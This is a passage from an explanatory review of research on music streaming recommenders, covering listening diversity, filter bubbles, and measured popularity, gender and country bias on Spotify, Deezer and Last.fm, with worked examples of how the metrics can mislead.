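The Spotify team sorted plays into two groups. "Organic" plays came from a search, the listener's own collection or a playlist that another user had made. "Programmed" plays came from personalised playlists such as Discover Weekly, from curated playlists, or from radio stations that the software builds around one song. The team then calculated the generalist-specialist score separately for each group. In full, the score is

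μ = (1/W) Σⱼ wⱼ sⱼ

GS = (1/W) Σⱼ wⱼ (sⱼ · μ) / (‖sⱼ‖ ‖μ‖)

where sⱼ is the vector of song j, wⱼ the number of times the listener played it, and W their total number of plays. A high score means narrow listening.

For the vast majority of subscribers, programmed listening was narrower than self-chosen listening. The team compared only paying subscribers because Spotify's free version restricts what people can play on demand. The gap was smaller for listeners over 45 than for those aged 18 to 24, because the older group's self-chosen listening was narrower and their programmed listening was broader. Men and women hardly differed.

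The score tends to be higher when there are fewer songs to average, which could exaggerate the gap. If someone plays n different songs once each, with vectors of equal length and a cosine of c between every pair, the score is √((1 + (n − 1)c)/n). With c = 0.25, the score is 0.50 for 500 songs, 0.51 for 50 and 0.63 for five, although the music is equally varied in all three cases. A subscriber with 500 self-chosen songs and five programmed ones would therefore seem to have narrower programmed listening even if both sets reflected the same taste. Anderson and colleagues don't describe a correction for this when they compare the two scores. The effect is tiny by 50 songs, so it matters mainly for people who rarely use programmed music.

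Sparse data also distorts measures of diversity outside music. *When Exposure Is Not Attention* (2026), an analysis of news recommendations, reports an entropy of 0.84 for the categories of recommended articles and 0.54 for the categories of clicked ones. Part of this gap arose because the log contained too few clicks per reader.

### Listeners who broadened and listeners who left

Breadth of listening is a fairly stable trait. After adjusting for how much people listened, Anderson and colleagues found that subscribers' breadth scores in July 2018 had a correlation of 0.72 with their scores a month later and 0.56 with their scores a year later.

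The team compared subscribers whose listening had become more varied over the year with those whose listening had become less varied. The first group got more of its plays from personal libraries and playlists, and fewer from radio, editorial playlists and charts. The researchers conclude that people broaden their listening by shifting away from programmed music. However, their chart covers only plays from July 2019. Showing a shift would also require the same data for July 2018, because the people who broadened may have listened to less programmed music all along.

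Broad listeners were also less likely to leave Spotify and more likely to move from the free version to a subscription. The table shows how often users did each within a year of July 2018, as the difference in percentage points from the average for all users.

| Outcome after a year | Narrowest listeners | Broadest listeners |
|---|---|---|
| Left, among the least active subscribers | +30 | +5 |
| Left, among highly active subscribers | +3 | −7 |
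| Subscribed, among the most active free users | +3 | +38 |

These gaps are large, and among active subscribers, staying was more closely linked to how widely people listened than to how much. This doesn't show that broadening customers' tastes would help Spotify keep them. As the researchers acknowledge, an enthusiastic music lover may both listen widely and keep paying. Shared accounts might also produce the pattern, since a parent's jazz and a toddler's nursery rhymes would look like one person's broad taste, and a family has more reason to keep the subscription.

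Anderson and colleagues ran a randomised test on a different question. For one week, it covered 540,000 users of the free version who opened one of seven "All Out" playlists, each devoted to a decade of music. One of three methods selected each user's songs from a pool of more than 400. The first chose the most popular songs, and the second chose those closest to the listener's taste profile. The third was a neural network trained to predict whether the listener would play a song to the end.

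| Comparison | Listeners | Plays | Skips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closeness to taste instead of popularity | Broad | +10.03% | +4.71% |
| Closeness to taste instead of popularity | Narrow | +25.66% | +2.89% |
| Neural network instead of closeness to taste | Broad | +1.82% | +0.90% |
| Neural network instead of closeness to taste | Narrow | +1.30% | −9.76% |

Choosing songs close to a person's past listening therefore worked for everyone in the short run, but more than twice as well for people whose listening was already narrow. The researchers counted plays and skips but did not report whether anyone's listening later narrowed. The test helps explain why a service would recommend more of the same, but it can't show that doing so creates a filter bubble.

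### Algorithms and editors on Deezer

Spotify's "programmed" category includes playlists that human editors compile, so algorithms may not be the only cause of its narrowness. In *Follow the guides*, Villermet, Poiroux and colleagues (2021) separated editorial from algorithmic recommendations on Deezer, a French streaming service. They analysed about 51 million plays by 8,639 paying subscribers in France over the whole of 2019. They counted a play as editorial if Deezer's staff had chosen the songs, even if an algorithm had chosen which users saw the playlist.

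The team expected recommendations to affect people differently, so it first divided the subscribers into four groups by how they reached their music. The groups have no sharp boundaries, and the researchers compare them to income brackets. In the table, the three percentages after the subscriber count describe a typical member of each group.

| Group | Subscribers | Self-chosen | Algorithmic | Editorial | Different songs per play | Share of plays going to the top 73 artists |
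|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm-leaning | 989 | 36% | 58% | 6% | 0.39 | 17% |
| Editor-leaning | 655 | 55% | 7% | 38% | 0.41 | 29% |
| Mostly self-chosen | 1,614 | 70% | 23% | 7% | 0.38 | 22% |
| Almost all self-chosen | 5,381 | 94% | 2% | 4% | 0.28 | 29% |

People who chose nearly everything themselves repeated songs the most, even compared with others who listened equally often. Most paying users were in this group, so recommendations supplied only a small part of what they heard on Deezer in 2019.

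Within each group, people repeated songs more in the mode they used most. Villermet and colleagues suggest that listeners return to familiar music in their preferred mode and explore in the others. But much of the difference may arise because the ratio of different songs to total plays falls as plays increase. If someone picks songs at random from the same 100 every time, ten plays will include about 9.6 different songs, a ratio of 0.96, while 1,000 plays will include all 100, a ratio of 0.10. A rarely used mode will therefore look more exploratory even if the person chooses songs the same way in every mode.

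The results for popularity are clearer. A quarter of all plays went to 73 artists, while the quarter that went to the least popular artists was spread over 166,869. Algorithms supplied 14% of all plays but 9% of plays of the top 73 artists. Editors supplied 7% and 8% respectively. In all four groups of listeners, algorithmic plays leaned towards less popular artists and editorial plays towards more popular ones. Differences between the groups therefore can't fully explain the contrast, though people in every group may still use the two kinds of playlist on different occasions.

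A single "programmed" category would average these opposite tendencies. Villermet and colleagues propose the term "filter niches" instead of "filter bubbles" because the link between recommendation and variety depended on the kind of recommendation and the kind of listener.

They also collected a year of broadcasts from 39 French radio stations. Most stations repeated songs more than any of the four groups did. The exceptions were France Musique and FIP, two eclectic public stations that repeated songs less than all four groups. Volume affects this comparison too, because a station that plays 12 songs an hour makes about 105,000 plays a year, against 5,900 for the average subscriber, giving it far more chances to repeat songs. The subscribers were close to the middle of the stations in the popularity of the artists they heard.

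### Repetition is not the same as range

The Spotify study found algorithmic listening narrower than self-chosen listening, while the Deezer study found the most repetition among people who used hardly any recommendations. These results are compatible because the first concerns the range of music people hear and the second concerns how often they replay it. Someone who replays 50 favourites from ten genres repeats a lot but ranges widely, whereas someone who plays a bluegrass station for 500 tracks may hear only bluegrass without any song repeating.

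The two kinds of variety are only weakly related. Mok, Way and colleagues (2022), in *The Dynamics of Exploration on Spotify*, followed 100,000 American subscribers from 2016 to 2019. They based their measure of breadth on the generalist-specialist score. Its correlation with weekly turnover, the share of a week's plays that went to songs the person hadn't played the week before, was 0.15. Over the full four years, its correlation with the rate at which people discovered new songs was 0.19.

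Older listeners can appear either more exploratory or narrower in their tastes, depending on the measure. Listeners aged 18 to 24 discovered the fewest new songs per play and had the lowest weekly turnover. But their listening became more varied over the four years, while people over 45 ended up with the least varied listening.

The scale of measurement matters as well. In *Mechanisms of cultural diversity in urban populations* (Lee, Jacoby and colleagues, 2025), one of the largest recent studies of its kind, the researchers analysed four weeks of listening by 2.5 million Deezer users in France, Brazil and Germany. To measure how much people in an area differed from one another, they sampled 1,000 self-chosen plays and calculated

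D = exp(−Σ p ln p)

where p is each song's share of the plays. The result is an effective number of songs. If D is 900, the plays are as varied as if they were spread evenly over 900 songs.

Areas in Brazil were the least varied, with an average of 886, against 936 in France and 962 in Germany, so Brazilians shared the most music with their neighbours. But individual Brazilians had slightly broader listening than people in the other two countries, with 39.5 on a scale from 0 to 100, against 39.1 in Germany and 39.0 in France. Algorithms can't directly explain either ranking, because both measures exclude algorithmic plays.

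### Before and after streaming

Another way to look for narrowing is to follow people as they start using a streaming service. In *Changing Their Tune*, Datta, Knox and Bronnenberg (2018) did this with records from a third-party service that tracked its members' listening across many devices and programs. They identified 448 people who started using Spotify during a 62-week period beginning in May 2014, and matched each with a similar person who didn't. They then compared how the two groups' listening changed, a method called difference in differences. For example, if adopters' listening grew by 60% and non-adopters' by 10% over the same weeks, only the difference would count as Spotify's effect.

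The table shows the estimated effect on each week's listening across all platforms, not just Spotify.

| Weekly measure | First two weeks | Weeks 2–24 | Week 25 onwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plays | +132% | +63% | +49% |
| Different artists | +62% | +31% | +32% |
| Different songs | +49% | +30% | +31% |
| Different genres | +43% | +23% | +22% |

Part of the gain in variety came from playing more music. In the long run, adopters' plays grew by more than the number of different artists they heard, which suggests slightly fewer different artists per play. This comparison is rough because the artist estimates leave out weeks in which someone played nothing.

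Other measures point towards broader listening. The Herfindahl index, which adds up the squares of each artist's share of a person's weekly plays, fell from 0.20 to about 0.165, roughly equivalent to splitting plays equally among six artists instead of five. New artists made up 15% of the artists people heard in a week before adoption, and this share rose by about 3 percentage points in the long run. Averaged over the period after adoption, it rose by about 5 points among people whose earlier listening was more concentrated than the median, and by about 2 points among the rest.

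As listeners explored more, the share of newly found artists they played more than once fell by 4 percentage points in the long run, from 60% before they adopted streaming. But each person's most-played new song came closer in plays to their overall favourite. Trying music costs nothing extra on a streaming service, so people can sample more songs they won't like and still end up with better finds.

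Datta and his co-authors mostly measured the effect of cheap access to a large catalogue, not the effect of a recommender. Spotify introduced Discover Weekly on 20 July 2015, less than two weeks before their data ended, and made its other important changes to recommendations in the last 16 weeks of the data. Both the people who adopted Spotify and those who never did had joined the tracking service to get music recommendations, so both groups were exposed to them.

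Streaming can therefore broaden listening even if algorithmic listening is relatively narrow. Suppose someone with a collection of 200 songs joins a service that offers 30 million. The music they choose themselves spreads into new genres, while the service's playlists stay closer to what they already like. Those playlists may still be broader than the old collection. Datta and colleagues compared the new listening with the old collection, and the Spotify team compared self-chosen with algorithmic listening on the service. Coavoux and Aussant (2025), in *Streaming Platforms, Filter Bubbles, and Cultural Inequalities*, also read their survey comparison as evidence against a filter bubble, although they found that platforms widen the gap between social groups in how varied their listening is. None of these comparisons shows what the same subscriber would hear with the whole catalogue and no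 recommender.

### Why the correlations can mislead

People who use recommendations a lot differ from those who don't. In the Deezer data from 2023, Lee and colleagues found that men used algorithmic streams more than women in all three countries. In France and Brazil, people in populous areas used them slightly less than people elsewhere. Self-chosen listening was also broader in populous areas, and it was broadest among people in their late twenties. A simple comparison of heavy and light users of recommendations could therefore mistake the effect of living in a populous area for the effect of an algorithm.

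Even one person may use algorithmic playlists and choose their own music on different occasions. Someone might play an automatic piano playlist for four hours while working each day, then search for whatever they want to hear in the evening. Their algorithmic listening will look narrow because they wanted four hours of quiet piano. Without the playlist, they might have put one piano album on repeat, which would be narrower still. Researchers can't rule this out from a log that records only what played and how it started. *Familiarizing with Music* (2025) links Deezer users' streaming data to their survey answers, which is more promising because researchers can then compare listeners who want different amounts of discovery.

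*Project Qualia* (2026) warns that Last.fm's records don't distinguish songs that a service played automatically from songs that the listener selected. A study that treats these records as people's own choices may also be measuring the recommender's choices. This applies to the Last.fm data that Barlacchi and colleagues used to start their simulation. Yandex's open dataset, described in *Yambda-5B* (2025), avoids the problem by marking each event as organic or driven by a recommendation. Outside researchers can use it to repeat the Spotify comparison, though the labels don't show why a listener chose one mode or the other.

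Changes in people's lives may also alter both their taste and their use of a service. Kim, Askin and Evans (2024), in *Disrupted routines anticipate musical exploration*, analysed more than 100 million plays by tens of thousands of listeners and found that people's tastes became more varied when they visited new cities and countries, and during the COVID-19 lockdowns. A person who moves abroad may start searching for local bands and so rely less on automatic playlists. In the log, it would look as if relying less on the playlists had broadened their taste.

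The same difficulty affects Datta and colleagues' results, since people may join Spotify when their interest in music revives. The researchers tested whether adopters were already diverging from their matches before they joined, and found no sign of it. They also used late adopters as a comparison group for early ones. These checks make it unlikely that a lasting difference between the groups explains the results, but they can't rule out a burst of enthusiasm that begins in the week someone signs up. Mok and colleagues found that people discover new music in concentrated spells, and that one exploratory week tends to follow another. A temporary burst could help explain the surge in the first two weeks after adoption, but it is a less convincing explanation for gains that lasted more than six months.

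Broad taste may also lead people to use recommendations less. A taste profile that averages funk and Gregorian chant may suit neither interest, so a listener who likes both has good reason to ignore the resulting playlist and search instead. Spotify's own experiment fits this explanation, since choosing songs close to a listener's taste worked much better for people with narrow taste. If people with broad taste use recommendations less for this reason, listening records will show a link between recommendations and narrow taste even if the software has never narrowed anyone's. To test whether recommendations narrow taste, a service has to give similar people different recommendations at random and measure the variety of what they play, as Spotify has done with podcasts.

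## Measured bias by popularity, gender and country

A listening log reflects both the recommender's choices and the listener's. To examine the recommender alone, researchers train an algorithm on public listening data and look at the lists it produces before anyone has listened to them. They compare the share of hits, music by women or music by local artists in those lists with the share in the users' past listening. This is the usual way to look for bias amplification, and it needs no cooperation from a streaming service.

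### Comparing shares

Suppose women account for 20% of the artists in 100 listeners' histories, and a system recommends ten artists to each listener, filling 1,000 places. A common measure of the difference, called bias disparity, is

BD = (share of recommendations − share of histories) / share of histories

The table applies it to three possible systems.

| System | Places for women | Places for men | BD for women | BD for men |
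|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 200 | 800 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 150 | 850 | −25% | +6% |
| C | 240 | 760 | +20% | −5% |

System A reproduces the imbalance in the histories, System B amplifies it and System C reduces it. Under System B, the shares for women and men both shift by five percentage points, but the measured change is four times as large for women because the formula divides the shift by each group's starting share.

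The formula also uses past listening as its benchmark. If women make up 30% of the artists in the catalogue, system A gives them less than that share while matching what people play.

The method of averaging can reverse the result. Suppose one listener has played 90 artists, of whom 10% are women, and another has played 10, of whom 60% are women. Women make up 15% of the combined histories, but the average of the two listeners' shares is 35%. If the system gives each listener a list with 20% women, it has raised women's share by a third relative to the combined histories but cut it by more than two-fifths relative to the average.

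### Hits and niche tastes

The best-known measurement of popularity bias from the user's side is in *The Unfairness of Popularity Bias in Recommendation* (Abdollahpouri, Burke and colleagues, 2019), which used the same million MovieLens film ratings that Mansoury and colleagues later used in their simulation. The study defined popular films as the most-rated 20% and divided users by the share of popular films among those they had rated. For the "niche" fifth of users, more than half of the films they had rated were outside the popular group. For the "blockbuster" fifth, over 85% were popular on average. The team tuned four personalised algorithms to similar accuracy and had each recommend ten films per user.

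Popular films took a larger share of the recommendations than of the ratings in every group, including the blockbuster fans. Most of the algorithms recommended popular films almost exclusively, rather than matching the mix of popular and obscure films each user had rated. Niche users saw the largest increase and so got the poorest match to their tastes, although they had rated the most films per person.

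The team also measured popularity lift. They defined a film's popularity as the share of users who had rated it, averaged this over each user's films and then over each group, and calculated the percentage by which the average was higher in the recommendations. Niche users had the largest lift under every algorithm, partly because lift is relative to a group's starting average, and theirs is low. If average popularity rises from 0.05 to 0.15 for niche users and from 0.20 to 0.30 for blockbuster fans, both averages rise by 0.10, but the lift is 200% for the first group and 50% for the second. A list of nothing but hits still serves niche users badly, but the lift exaggerates how much worse off they are than everyone else.

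Later tests outside music found a similar pattern. In *User-centered Evaluation of Popularity Bias in Recommender Systems* (2021), no group of film viewers got recommendations that matched its taste for popular films, and niche viewers again fared worst. *The Unfairness of Popularity Bias in Book Recommendation* (2022) reports that most algorithms recommended mainly popular books to readers with niche or diverse tastes, and that these readers got less accurate recommendations.

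Kowald, Schedl and Lex (2019), in *The Unfairness of Popularity Bias in Music Recommendation*, repeated the film study with 3,000 Last.fm users and 352,805 artists. They divided the users into three groups of 1,000 by how closely their listening overlapped with everyone else's. Most of the algorithms recommended artists who were more popular than those each group usually listened to. The increase was about the same for all three groups, except when the system recommended only the most popular artists. Kowald and his co-authors suspect that the results differed from those for films because the music catalogue is much larger.

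Niche listeners got the least accurate predictions. The table shows the average error in predicting how much a user played an artist, on a scale from 0 to 1,000.

| Method | Least mainstream | Medium | Most mainstream |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average play counts | 43.0 | 33.9 | 40.7 |
| Similar users | 49.8 | 42.5 | 46.0 |
| Similar users, adjusted for averages | 46.6 | 37.6 | 43.3 |
| Matrix factorisation | 38.5 | 30.6 | 37.3 |

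The errors for niche listeners were only 3% to 8% larger than those for the most mainstream listeners. Both groups got clearly less accurate recommendations than the listeners in between, who had each played about 715 artists, compared with about 500 in the other two groups. The amount of data the system has on a listener may therefore matter more than how unusual their taste is. However, in another comparison of Last.fm listeners, *Transparency, Privacy, and Fairness in Recommender Systems* (2024) describes the recommendations for people with tastes outside the mainstream as substantially less accurate.

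The choice of accuracy measure matters too. *Exploring Popularity Bias in Music Recommendation Models and Commercial Steaming Services* (2022) tested newer algorithms on the same 3,000 people. It measured accuracy as the chance that the system ranks a hidden artist from the listener's history above an artist the listener hadn't played. The most accurate algorithm scored almost the same for niche listeners (0.957) as for mainstream ones (0.961).

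| Method | Accuracy | Popularity of recommended artists, relative to users' own |
|---|---|---|
| SLIM, a sparse linear model | 0.961 | 3.5 times |
| Multi-VAE, a neural network | 0.956 | 3.0 times |
| WRMF, a form of matrix factorisation | 0.929 | 2.6 times |
| Most popular artists for everyone | 0.920 | 7.2 times |
| Random artists | 0.500 | 0.03 times |

A system with no personalisation scored close to WRMF because the hidden artists were often popular. Engineers who choose algorithms by this kind of score will therefore tend to choose ones that favour popular artists. But accuracy doesn't always require more popularity bias. In Kowald and colleagues' test, matrix factorisation had both the smallest errors and the least popularity bias of the personalised methods.

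### Different appetites for popularity

Recommendations can match the average popularity of the music a listener plays and still suit them poorly. For example, if half of their plays go to global hits and half to obscure local bands, a system that recommends only moderately well-known artists might get the average right while suiting neither taste.

*Aligning Recommendations with User Popularity Preferences* (Schirmer, Martynec and colleagues, 2026) compares the whole spread of popularity in a user's recommendations with the spread in their history. The researchers, most of whom work at Amazon Music, sort the recommendations from least to most popular and measure how much of the history is less popular than the middle one. If the two match well, the share is 50%. They repeat the check at other points in the list, so 80% of the history should be less popular than the recommendation four-fifths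 of the way up. Each user's error score is the average of the squared gaps between the actual and expected shares.

They applied this to a model that predicts the next item from the order of past choices, using two sets of film ratings, a set of beer reviews and a record of places people visited in Tokyo. The model matched people's taste for popular places well. For films and beer, the median recommendation was more popular than only about 45% of the average user's history, so the recommendations were slightly too obscure. They also varied too little in popularity.

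Abdollahpouri and colleagues had found far too many hits in recommendations from one of the same film datasets. The two results are compatible. The studies used different algorithms, and Schirmer and colleagues mainly assessed lists of 100 items, which must reach further beyond the hits than lists of ten. They also looked at the middle of the list rather than the average, which a few enormous hits can pull up.

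In Schirmer and colleagues' tests, methods for correcting popularity bias that pushed everyone towards less popular items usually made the match with users' tastes worse, because some people like hits and weren't getting enough of them. None of the four datasets was about music, but the objection applies to any service that assumes every listener wants fewer hits.

### Test accounts on commercial services

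The algorithms in these tests are public and were trained on small samples. *Exploring Popularity Bias in Music Recommendation Models and Commercial Steaming Services* tested whether commercial services behave the same way, using twelve accounts created on each of Spotify, Amazon Music and YouTube Music. Each account followed the ten favourite artists of a real Last.fm user and played one song by each. The next day, the study collected the first ten new artists from each account's personalised mixes.

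They found almost none of the bias they had found in the public algorithms. By Spotify's own popularity score, the artists recommended on Spotify were on average exactly as popular as the followed ones, while those recommended on Amazon Music were 13% less popular and those on YouTube Music 6% more popular. By the number of the 3,000 Last.fm users who had played them, the recommended artists were between 12% and 32% less popular on all three services. The second measure may have understated the popularity of newer stars, since the Last.fm data was several years old.

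With twelve accounts per service, the test could easily have missed a moderate bias. On YouTube Music, niche listeners' recommendations scored 58.0 for popularity, against 52.8 for the artists they followed, but the difference was not statistically significant. The accounts were also only one day old, so the test couldn't measure the effects of years of feedback. Still, the public algorithms had roughly tripled the popularity of what people heard, and the test would probably have detected an effect that large. Commercial services use many more signals than a list of past artists and may adjust the ranking afterwards, so a public algorithm is a poor guide to the size of the bias on Spotify.

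### Female artists' share

In *Exploring Artist Gender Bias in Music Recommendation* (2020), Shakespeare, Porcaro and colleagues applied the bias disparity formula to two Last.fm datasets, one from autumn 2008. In the newer dataset, women made up about 18% of the artists whose gender the team could identify and about 16% of the most-played fifth. The team tested four algorithms, each recommending five artists per listener.

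All four methods increased male artists' share of recommendations and reduced female artists' share, for both male and female listeners. The change was largest when the system recommended the most popular artists, and smallest with matrix factorisation and a method based on similar users. This suggests that part of the gender bias comes from popularity bias. If women make up a smaller share of popular artists than of lesser-known ones, a system that favours popular artists will also favour men, even if it uses no information about gender.

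The researchers then repeated the test with listeners for whom women made up more than 60% of the artists they played. Few listeners qualified, so the samples shrank to 100 people in one collection and 400 in the other. For these listeners the bias reversed, and the recommendations contained a larger share of women than their listening histories did. The algorithms therefore exaggerated whichever preference was in the majority, which for most listeners on Last.fm is a preference for male artists.

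It is hard to say how large the effect would be in practice, for two reasons. The personalised systems chose their five artists from only ten, all of whom the listener had already played, so the gender balance could not change much. The formula also pools the listening histories, which gives more weight to people who have played many artists, while every listener counts equally in the recommendations. If those people play a different share of women than other listeners do, the formula can show a change even when each person's list matches their own history.

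Gender labels are a bigger problem. Shakespeare and colleagues took them from MusicBrainz, an open music encyclopedia, and could identify the gender of only 27% of artists in the newer collection and 31% in the older one. They classified bands by majority, so a band with three men and two women counted as male, and they excluded a band with two of each. They also excluded artists who were neither male nor female. A test like this can't measure how recommenders treat non-binary artists, and it provides little information about mixed bands.

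The Conversation's *Music recommendation algorithms exclude female artists but we can change that* similarly reports that a widely used public algorithm was more likely to pick men. The result comes from the research project "Break the Loop", which also proposed a remedy.

By contrast, *Artist Gender Representation in Music Streaming* (Epps-Darling, Bouyer and Cramer, 2020), which used Spotify's own data, found that listeners played fewer women and mixed-gender groups than men, but that the proportion of women was slightly higher in recommended plays than in self-chosen ones. This suggests that Spotify's recommendations largely mirrored the gap and did not widen it.

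The recommended plays include editors' playlists, as in Anderson and colleagues' study, and people may use recommendations for different kinds of music from those they search for. Suppose women account for 40% of pop plays and 10% of metal plays, whether the plays are recommended or searched for. If someone gets pop from playlists and searches for metal, the share of women will be four times as high in their recommended plays as in their searched plays, even though neither the editors nor the algorithm favoured anyone. Epps-Darling and her co-authors found that the proportion of women did vary by genre.

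An average for the whole service can also miss a problem in one genre. In September 2019, the country singer Martina McBride complained about how few women Spotify suggested for a playlist called "country music". The research project SongData repeated the experiment, refreshing the suggestions until a woman appeared, and reported similar results in *Reflecting on Spotify's Recommender System*. Because the playlist was new, the shortage of women probably reflected how Spotify represented country music in general more than one listener's taste. However, a single informal trial can't show how often this happens.

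Popularity bias may also vary with a listener's gender. In *Analyzing Item Popularity Bias of Music Recommender Systems* (2021), most of the seven algorithms tested on Last.fm users produced stronger popularity bias for women than for men. *Transparency, Privacy, and Fairness in Recommender Systems* reports that SLIM was the only personalised algorithm that did not. SLIM also had the strongest popularity bias in the test of newer algorithms on 3,000 listeners, so an algorithm can treat two groups equally and still recommend too many hits to both.

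### Local and American music

Critics in smaller countries worry that recommenders trained on everyone's listening will promote American music over local music. Lesota, Parada-Cabaleiro and colleagues tested this in *Traces of Globalization in Online Music Consumption Patterns* (2022), using two years of Last.fm data from nearly 13,000 users. In the average country, American artists already accounted for about 40% of listening.

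Two algorithms trained on the same data produced different country biases, so the data alone didn't determine the result. In every country outside the United States, NeuMF, a neural network that learns how to match users with tracks, recommended more American music than people had been playing. In Germany, the American share rose from about 40% to about 50%. ItemKNN, an older method based on similar items, gave listeners in Japan, Turkey, Italy and Finland considerably more domestic music than they had been playing.

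A follow-up, *Oh, Behave! Country Representation Dynamics Created by Feedback Loops* (Lesota, Geiger and colleagues, 2024), looked at what happens when the system learns from its own recommendations. This is still unusual, as 115 of the 127 studies in a survey cited by *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* tested their systems on past data without ever updating the model. The researchers simulated 100 rounds of recommendations to almost 12,000 Last.fm users. In each round, every simulated user picked one new track from a list of ten, with a 15% chance of picking the top track and a 6% chance of picking the last, and the researchers then retrained the algorithm.

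At the start, local music made up 18% of the average user's history. The table shows the change in each share after 100 rounds, as a percentage of the original share.

| Algorithm | Local share of recommendations | US share of recommendations | Local share of users' histories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most popular tracks | −47.5% | +15.6% | −22.5% |
| NeuMF | −39.7% | +17.0% | −19.5% |
| MultiVAE | −21.2% | +7.5% | −10.5% |
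| BPR | −6.6% | +3.5% | −7.0% |
| LightGCN | −3.5% | +0.5% | −3.6% |
| ItemKNN | +0.4% | +4.8% | +2.1% |

Under NeuMF, local music fell from 18% to about 11% of recommendations. Most of the algorithms were already biased in the first round. Retraining increased the bias under NeuMF and MultiVAE, but under BPR and ItemKNN the local share seemed to drift back towards its original level. A feedback loop can therefore increase or reduce an initial bias, depending on the algorithm.

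ItemKNN's result in the table looks almost perfect only because its errors cancelled out. Local music's share of users' histories rose by 28.5% in Poland and fell by 15% in the United Kingdom. Measured user by user, ItemKNN changed the mix of local, American and other music more than any other personalised algorithm. Yet it best preserved users' mix of popular and obscure tracks, so fixing popularity bias would not necessarily fix an imbalance between countries.

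American music didn't always replace local music. Under BPR, the local share of Norwegian users' histories fell by 39%, and music from countries other than the United States filled much of the gap. The American share showed no statistically significant rise. Lesota and colleagues conclude that local music may lose share because it starts with a small one, whether or not one large country dominates.

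The simulation probably overstates how quickly real listening would change. Users could choose only from the recommendations and could never replay a track, as in Mansoury and colleagues' simulation. The average user also began with only about 194 tracks, so simulated choices made up roughly a third of the final history.

### When the labels decide the result

The findings on local music also depend heavily on who is listening and how researchers define "local". Matrosova, Louail and colleagues (2024), a team that includes researchers at Deezer, repeated the 2022 test in *Do Recommender Systems Promote Local Music?* with 30,000 Deezer users, split equally between France, Germany and Brazil. They first reproduced the original results on Last.fm. In all three countries, with the same labels and lists of ten tracks, both algorithms recommended more local music to Deezer users, on average, than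 those users played.

Last.fm users are not typical listeners. The songs its French users played most included decades-old tracks by Portishead, Radiohead and The Verve, whereas French Deezer users mostly played recent hits, many of them French rap. In Brazil, local music's share of listening was 2.5 times as high on Deezer as on Last.fm. If a recommender trained on Last.fm data seems to recommend too little Brazilian music, the reason may be that the Brazilian users in the data rarely play it.

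Matrosova and colleagues then compared three sets of country labels. Deezer records both where an artist comes from and where they are mainly active, and MusicBrainz has its own label. The table shows what share of labelled plays on Deezer went to local artists under each set of labels.

| Listeners in | Country of activity | Country of origin | MusicBrainz |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | 50% | 34% | 38% |
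| Germany | 40% | 30% | 33% |
| Brazil | 48% | 37% | 38% |

Either half or a third of French listening is local, depending on how an artist's country is defined. The definition can also reverse the direction of an algorithm's measured bias. In Germany, NeuMF was biased against local music when artists were assigned to their country of activity, and in favour of it when they were assigned to their country of origin. Both definitions are valid, since an artist may be born in one country and become famous in another. Some country labels do look like mistakes, however. The paper's list of songs popular with French Last.fm users labels the Norwegian band a-ha as Dutch.

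Many tracks have no country label. MusicBrainz covered 76% of French users' plays but only 38% of Brazilian users'. Among labelled plays, users in both countries listened to the same proportion of local music. Counting every unlabelled play as foreign gives a local share of 29% in France and 14% in Brazil. The true share for Brazil could be anywhere between 14% and 76%, because any of the 62% of plays without a label might be Brazilian music.

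The number of recommended tracks and the choice of training data could also change the direction of the bias. NeuMF starts from random settings, so it sometimes gave opposite results in different runs by chance. The most robust country result was that Brazil had the strongest bias in favour of local music in almost all these variations on Deezer. This is evidence that recommenders do not inevitably crowd out local artists.

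### Recommenders built on language models

A large language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, can also recommend music to someone who lists artists they like. Shares can be compared in the same way, using the listed artists as the listening history. If 20% of the listed artists are American but 60% of the recommended ones are, the model has shifted the balance toward American artists for that listener.

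It is harder to tell whether a language model has amplified a bias or reproduced one. A conventional recommender learns from a log of plays, in which researchers can count the share of female or American artists. A language model learns mostly from text, where a famous singer may appear in thousands of articles and a local band in none. How often artists are written about may not match how often they are played, so even a model that faithfully reproduced its training text could recommend too many famous artists for a particular listener.

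One global star can dominate the average popularity of a short list. A measure reviewed by Schirmer and colleagues, from research on language models as recommenders, reduces this effect by averaging the logarithm of each item's popularity. If four artists have 1,000 listeners each and a fifth has ten million, the ordinary average is about two million, while averaging the logarithms and converting back gives about 6,300.

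### Quality and inherited advantage

All these comparisons use past listening as a neutral record of taste, but it also reflects which artists had radio play, marketing budgets and earlier recommendations. A recommender can therefore pass the test by reproducing an advantage that another system created.

Some of the imbalance arises before an artist has many listeners. For the poster *Gender representation in music streaming* (2020), Epps-Darling and her co-authors checked the gender of 1,330 Spotify artists by hand. Women made up a larger share of artists at the entry level than at the middle levels of popularity, and their share rose slightly again at the top. This could mean that women face more obstacles as they try to build an audience, though a snapshot can't follow individual careers. If they do, a recommender trained on plays will learn the resulting imbalance as if it reflected listeners'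 preferences.

One way to separate bias from merit is to compare songs with similar prospects, such as songs by women and men at the same position on a playlist. If the women's songs regularly go on to attract more plays, the playlist's compilers probably set a higher bar for women. If the women's songs do worse, the bar was probably lower. The number of women on the playlist isn't enough to identify either bias, because it also depends on how many women released suitable songs.

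Shakespeare and colleagues report that economists tested Spotify's playlists for gender bias, accounting for factors such as the artist's country, the song's characteristics and past streaming success. The economists found some evidence of bias both for and against women, a much less one-sided result than the raw shares would suggest.

Adjusting for success can hide bias, though. If women had fewer chances to build an audience in the past, comparing them only with men who have similar streaming figures removes that disadvantage from the calculation. Later success can also reflect listeners' bias as well as the quality of the music. Shakespeare and colleagues cite a survey of young Australians that found gender bias in their musical preferences. If some listeners skip songs because a woman is singing, those songs will get fewer plays than equally good songs by men, and a playlist that ranks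 them lower will look unbiased after the adjustment.

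## Randomised experiments on streaming services and online shops

People who play a lot of recommended music differ from people who don't, often in ways that listening logs don't record. A service can isolate the recommender's effect by randomly assigning users to different versions of it. If each group contains hundreds of thousands of people, the groups will have nearly the same mix of ages, tastes and habits, including traits that nobody measured. If their listening then differs by more than chance can explain, the recommender must be the cause.

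Most randomised experiments last a few weeks, whereas some of the simulated feedback loops needed months or years to take effect. The two versions compared also tend to differ in a single feature, such as one row of suggestions, while the rest of the app works the same way for both groups. Such a test measures only the effect of changing that row, not how the whole system affects people's listening.

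The groups may also share training data. Suppose niche songs get 20% of plays under the old version of a recommender and 30% under a new one, which a tenth of users receive. If the service trains both versions on everyone's plays, niche songs make up 21% of the plays that each version learns from. The new version then learns very little from the behaviour it causes, and that behaviour slightly affects the old version too. The test therefore measures the new version's first effect on what people play, but not the later effects of retraining it on those changed plays.

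### Podcasts on Spotify

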